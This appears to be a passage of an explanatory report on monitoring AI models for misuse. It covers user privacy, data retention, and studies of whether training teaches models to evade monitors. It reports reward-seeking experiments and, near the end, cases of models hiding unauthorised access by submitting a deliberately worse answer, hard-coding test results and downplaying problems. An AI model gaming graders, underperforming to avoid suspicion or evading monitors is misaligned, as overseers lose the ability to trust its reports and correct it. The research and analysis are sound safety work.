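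A monitor's performance also depends on what it judges. Some monitors that read the whole conversation for a harmful purpose did well on divided tasks but no better than guessing when the harmful instruction came from a tool. A monitor that had the same access but judged the agent's actions ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 98.5% of the time in the tool attacks and 95% in the divided tasks. This supports Magnet's approach of examining what the model produced. However, the same Gemma model wrote all the simulated conversations. The timing results also depend partly on a language model's labels for where the harm began in the divided tasks.

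### Wrongly flagged users

A monitor that compares accounts may refuse a harmless request partly because of what strangers wrote. The user then can't find the full cause in their own conversation, as they might if the monitor had judged that conversation alone. A security engineer could ask an ordinary question that the monitor clusters with an attacker's requests, and the provider could not show the engineer the evidence without revealing other people's conversations. An attacker might also add suspicious requests to a cluster to make a competitor's ordinary work look dangerous. Brown and colleagues warn in their instructions to the second model that their policy can block legitimate defensive work and cause harm through false positives.

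With its test error rates, Magnet would also raise many wrong flags in real traffic, where misuse is rare. If half of its test scenarios were harmful, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. On a service that one user in 10,000 misuses, the same error rates would produce nearly 500 wrong flags for each correct one.

Linking accounts on weaker evidence would catch some attackers who split their work across accounts, but it would also treat unrelated people who share an office network or a payment card as one user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that when a provider cannot link accounts, stronger protection generally means blocking more harmless users, while stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

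### Who keeps the conversations

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Stateful monitoring is more intrusive because the provider must keep some record after the conversation ends. In 2026, AI companies had a dispute over this with business customers who had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers.

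From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required such customers to accept 30-day storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one jailbreak. By default, staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged material, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

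Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report that called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Customers in regulated industries objected that they could not let an outside company store confidential material. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the requirement prompted companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models.

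OpenAI agreed that a provider needs context from several interactions but argued that its staff don't need access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks on content that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation. Customers can investigate the alert themselves and share the relevant material if they want to appeal.

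Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers will be able to keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. Eligible customers could use two of the covered models without data retention until the system was ready. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers will also have to staff the alert queue.

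These systems change who stores the conversations and who may read them, but software still analyses everything. Employees who dislike being monitored may now have their conversations read by their employer. If the customer's management is behind the misuse, sending it the flags would warn the people responsible. This matters less for stolen passwords or a rogue employee, which the customer has good reason to investigate. Separate storage could also make it harder to find a campaign that spans several customers, since a monitor like Brown and colleagues' compares requests from all of them.

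Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that, after written notice, it may deny specific customers zero retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that classifiers have flagged. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for developers for up to 30 days, or longer in some circumstances.

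People with personal subscriptions have less choice about data retention. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. Anthropic kept conversations from its consumer plans even before the new rule. GAO's investigators used subscriptions like these, so weaker privacy terms alone did not ensure that providers stopped misuse.

A provider using Magnet could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting each conversation and keeping only the inventory, which takes four bits in the example above. But without the text, a wrongly flagged user could not show that the language model had misread a session, and a long-lasting record of what someone could supposedly build is itself sensitive. Keeping the text for a limited period would allow appeals, if the user learns of the flag before the provider deletes the text.

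## Training studies: can a model learn to avoid its monitor

Storing more conversations helps a provider catch users who split a harmful project across conversations, but it helps less if the model itself shapes its answers to get past the monitor. Whether training can produce such a model is a separate question from whether today's models avoid monitors unprompted. The evidence on the second question is much harder to interpret.

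### When the monitor's score enters the reward

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If a developer subtracts a monitor's score from the reward, the monitor becomes part of the grader.

Suppose honest work on a task earns a reward of 7, while a forbidden shortcut earns 10 minus five times the monitor's score. If the monitor gives the shortcut a score of 0.9, the shortcut earns only 5.5, less than honest work. But if the model finds a version that scores 0.2, it earns 9. The penalty therefore encourages both better behavior and shortcuts that are harder for the monitor to detect. The monitor's average score falls in either case, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell which one the training has produced.

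A heavier penalty discourages the shortcut more but also makes false alarms more harmful. If the penalty is five times the monitor's score, the shortcut gets more reward than honest work whenever it scores below 0.6. At thirty times, it does so only below 0.1. But honest work that the monitor wrongly scored at 0.1 would then lose 3 of its 7 points, and the model would learn to avoid the words or subjects that caused the false alarm.

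Models can learn to evade a monitor when researchers deliberately train them to lower its score. In these studies, monitors that judge single tokens were easier to evade than those that judge the whole response. A provider would be more likely to produce this behavior by accident, while rewarding something else.

### How an unrewarded habit spreads

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such accidents with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the share of answers that show some habit after one round of selection:

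$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an answer that shows the habit and 0 for one that doesn't, $w$ measures how strongly selection favours the answer, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if selection favours answers with the habit more, on average, than the rest.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers open with a polite phrase that the grader ignores. If those answers receive an average reward of 8 and the others 6, and answers become more common in proportion to their reward, the covariance between having the phrase and the reward is 0.5 and the average reward is 7. The phrase's share then rises by 0.5/7, from 50% to about 57%. This can happen even if the phrase doesn't cause the higher reward, as long as it appears more often in good answers.

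The paper's simulation rewarded a small artificial model only for the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with high quality still became more common, and one that correlated with poor quality became rarer. A trait that none of the actions displayed could not spread.

A style of writing that happens to lower a monitor's score could therefore spread even if the score isn't part of the reward. Training also can't reinforce a hidden shortcut that the model never tries, so an accurate monitor might steer the model towards honest work before the model finds one that the monitor misses. That protection is fragile, because language models can already word things in a great many ways when reinforcement learning begins.

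Variety in the training tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking means working out what earns reward and doing that, which can succeed in many settings. In the model, it can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

Training on more kinds of task gives a model less opportunity to learn tricks that work on only one kind. If a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over ten kinds of task, only about 100 rounds can reinforce such a trick. With 100 kinds, only about ten can, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. If a monitor scores every task, satisfying the monitor is one of these general strategies. Honest work is another, as long as the monitor catches the shortcuts.

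### Models that learn to please their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they count a deployment monitor as a grader.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that acts to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the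 task at all costs, while company leaders demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

Both copies then received a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish it. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

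| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, an increase far too large to be chance with about 300 runs behind each figure. The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after seeing those about a grader that rewards finishing, so its gap came mostly from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

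The researchers also tested choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more likely on average to side with the grader during training, while its preferences among users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi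 K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

These results show that a model's honest behaviour can depend on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, and such behaviour may not last once the model concludes that nobody is checking. They do not show a model evading a streaming monitor. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the tests involved code, and the beliefs came from documents written for the experiment.

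Reward-seeking may also be hard to train away. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly earns the same reward as a well-behaved one, so training has nothing to penalise. In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising the model when it does misbehave may only change its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. They cite an earlier experiment in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

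### What models have done unprompted

Some recent models have tailored their work to a grader or a possible inspector without being told to. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is close to evading a monitor, although the model was disguising how it got its result rather than getting harmful text past a filter.

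The other evidence is weaker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code or playing down problems. A model can do these things without representing a monitor. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. A monitor that reads only the text can therefore miss this kind of reasoning, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as trying to deceive it.

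Models still don't seem very good at hiding. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents, including ones in which models broke into other companies' systems, left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning and in activity logs. An OpenAI report he links to says that when an agent reached an outside chatbot, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This evidence has the same gap as providers' misuse reports, since it would not include a model that hid successfully. Detection may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

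Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It also concedes that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. If they do recognise tests more often, that would weaken much of the evidence against strong covert capabilities. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

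METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They could not rule out misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for ruling it out confidently. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

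The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR's agreement depends on what the models can't yet do, so it may not apply to their successors.

### Whether to train on a monitor's signals

There is a good case for including a monitor's score in the reward. Without the penalty, the shortcut in the example always earns 10 and honest work always earns 7, so training pushes the model towards cheating. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Rewarding cheating may also have wider effects, since the models that Redwood Research trained to cheat became more sensitive to what they believed the grader wanted.

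A monitor that isn't used in training can stop a bad answer, but it can't make the model less likely to write another. Users then get more interrupted answers, and any bad answer the monitor misses reaches a user. Training on the monitor's signals makes most sense when the monitor catches nearly every shortcut the model can find, which is difficult to establish in advance. Where possible, a developer can avoid the dilemma by redesigning the task so that the shortcut gets no reward.

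A developer who trains a model on one monitor should keep at least one other out of training, to check whether the model's conduct has improved or merely become harder to detect. If the first monitor's alarms fall by 90% and the second's barely change, the model has probably learned to evade the first. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the text its models write while working towards an answer. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes the company as saying in September 2024 that it could not train policy compliance into that text if it wanted to use it for monitoring.

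Keeping a second monitor out of training means developers can't use its signal to improve the model, even when it reveals a fault. If they retrain the model until the second monitor stops flagging it, or train twenty versions and release the one it flags least, they have optimised against that monitor too. The second monitor should also differ from the first, because two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same cases. If the second monitor is a probe, developers need to test it again on the finished model, because training can change the activations it reads.

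Outsiders can judge a low alarm rate only if they know which monitors influenced the training. Anthropic has disclosed some of this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, lists a section on how far Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Apollo Research wants third-party assessments of training runs to become a standard part of AI safety. Publishing the details is risky because descriptions of real monitors could end up in the training data of later models, and Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on documents about graders. Providers could instead give the full details to an assessor under confidentiality and publish a summary, although readers would then have to trust the assessor.

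Developers should also prefer monitors that evaluate the whole response, because token-level monitors were much less robust in the training experiments. During training, the delay matters little because no user is waiting for the answer. In a live chat, the provider must either delay the answer or check it after the user has seen it. The provider can therefore still use a token-level monitor to stop the stream early, keep that monitor's scores out of the reward, and run a response-level check on the finished answer to find what the token-level monitor missed.
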